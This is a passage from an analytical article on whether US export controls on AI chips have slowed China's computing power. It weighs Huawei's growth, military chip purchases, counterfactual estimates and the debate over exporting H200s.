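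Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China's approach was "full-stack", from chips to models (Chan (2026)).

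This reply is right about Beijing's intentions, but 2022 is a poor baseline because the United States had already nearly shut down ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Chinese companies presumably learned then that American supplies could stop at any time. The older policy also doesn't explain why companies like Alibaba and Tencent, which prefer Nvidia chips, began buying so many domestic ones. American controls and Chinese government pressure probably both contributed.

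IFP makes the better argument that demand alone can't build up Huawei if it can't produce more chips. Chip controls push customers toward Huawei, but controls on chipmaking tools and memory keep it from supplying them. So far the second effect has been strong. Much of Huawei's growth in 2025 relied on silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so its market share rose faster than China's ability to make chips.

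The argument that controls backfire may be stronger for chipmaking tools. Chinese firms are buying the tools they can still get and developing substitutes for others. At Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-stacking machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. If controls on tools eventually lead China to build a complete supply chain of its own, the United States will have lost its best means of pressure. The effect on Huawei's output would take years to appear.

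Econometric research has mostly measured the cost to American firms. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied US companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The US companies' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment also fell. The study wasn't designed to show whether Chinese rivals got stronger, and its results cover export controls on Chinese companies generally, not just controls on AI chips.

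Market share is also a doubtful measure of American influence. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a way to spread around the world. A data center in Jakarta could buy all its chips from Nvidia and use them to run Kimi, a Chinese model, for its customers. Nvidia's market share would be high, but Indonesian companies would be building their products on a Chinese model.

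### Does China's military use American chips?

Before the controls, China's military was buying American AI chips. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in public Chinese military contracts from 2020, nearly all of them American designs from Nvidia, Intel and two smaller firms.

Reuters reported in January 2024, based on tender documents, that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model.

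The tender records show that the controls haven't stopped all military purchases, but not whether purchases have gone up or down. The military doesn't publish its most sensitive contracts. Chinese suppliers also have good reason not to name restricted chips now that American researchers read the documents, so a fall in the number of tenders might mean only that buyers had become more careful.

The quantities are also tiny compared with China's total. Six A100s have about as much processing power as two H100s. A military laboratory that needs a few servers can get them from a smuggler or a university even if the controls work well overall. The controls are more likely to limit military projects that need thousands of chips, but those projects are the least likely to appear in public records.

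China's military can also use commercial models without buying many chips itself. A US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers. If DeepSeek trained its models on American chips, the military benefited from those chips indirectly. A ban on sales to military users can't prevent this, which is the main argument for limiting the computing power of Chinese companies in general.

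### What China would have built without controls

None of these measures shows what the controls achieved, because none shows what would have happened without them. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't help much either, because the worldwide boom in demand for AI chips that followed ChatGPT began at almost the same time.

Nvidia's past sales give a rough baseline. The company told investors in November 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations had recently provided 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. If China alone had kept that share, it would have 2.4 to 3 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, assuming Nvidia chips make up about 60 percent of the world's 20 million. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that it has about 900,000, half of them smuggled.

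| | Without controls (illustration) | ChinaTalk's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | 2.4 to 3 million | 0.9 million |
| Chinese chips | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| Total inside China | 3.3 to 3.9 million | 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad | none | 1 million |
| Total | 3.3 to 3.9 million | 2.8 million |

On these assumptions, the controls cut computing power inside China by about half. But if Chinese companies rented abroad only because they couldn't buy, renting made up for much of the loss, and the overall reduction was about 15 to 28 percent.

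Each assumption is open to challenge. American companies have spent so heavily that China's share of Nvidia's sales might have fallen to 10 percent even without the controls, in which case the controls achieved much less. Huawei would have made more chips if it could have used TSMC freely, but it might have sold fewer if it had to compete with Nvidia.

Two think tanks have studied what would happen if Washington loosened the controls, which is an easier question. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures roughly agree, since they imply that Huawei will produce fewer than 3 million H100-equivalents from 2026 to 2028. CFR also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. If Epoch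 AI is right, that greatly underestimates Huawei's production after such an increase, because a hundred times its 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times Nvidia's output for 2026.

CFR's comparison shows how large the sales would be, but not how many of the H200s would merely replace Huawei chips.

IFP argues that exports would add to China's total chip supply, because Chinese factories can't meet the demand, and would do little to slow Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. It also estimates that Chinese developers could use older chips like the H200 to build training supercomputers as capable as American ones, at about 50 percent extra cost. Tang and Tran (2026) similarly conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 sales ease China's shortage in the short term without achieving the policy's stated aim.

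In 2026, BIS approved the export of nearly 880,000 chips to China, but few arrived, mainly because Beijing held them back. CFR's scenario of three million exports therefore looks unrealistic as a forecast. Beijing kept protecting its chipmakers from American competition, as IFP had expected.

But so few H200s have arrived in China that nobody can tell whether they would add to its supply or replace Huawei's chips. If Beijing lets in a few hundred thousand and Huawei still sells everything it makes, IFP will have been right. If Huawei is left with unsold chips, Jensen Huang's case for selling to China will look much stronger.
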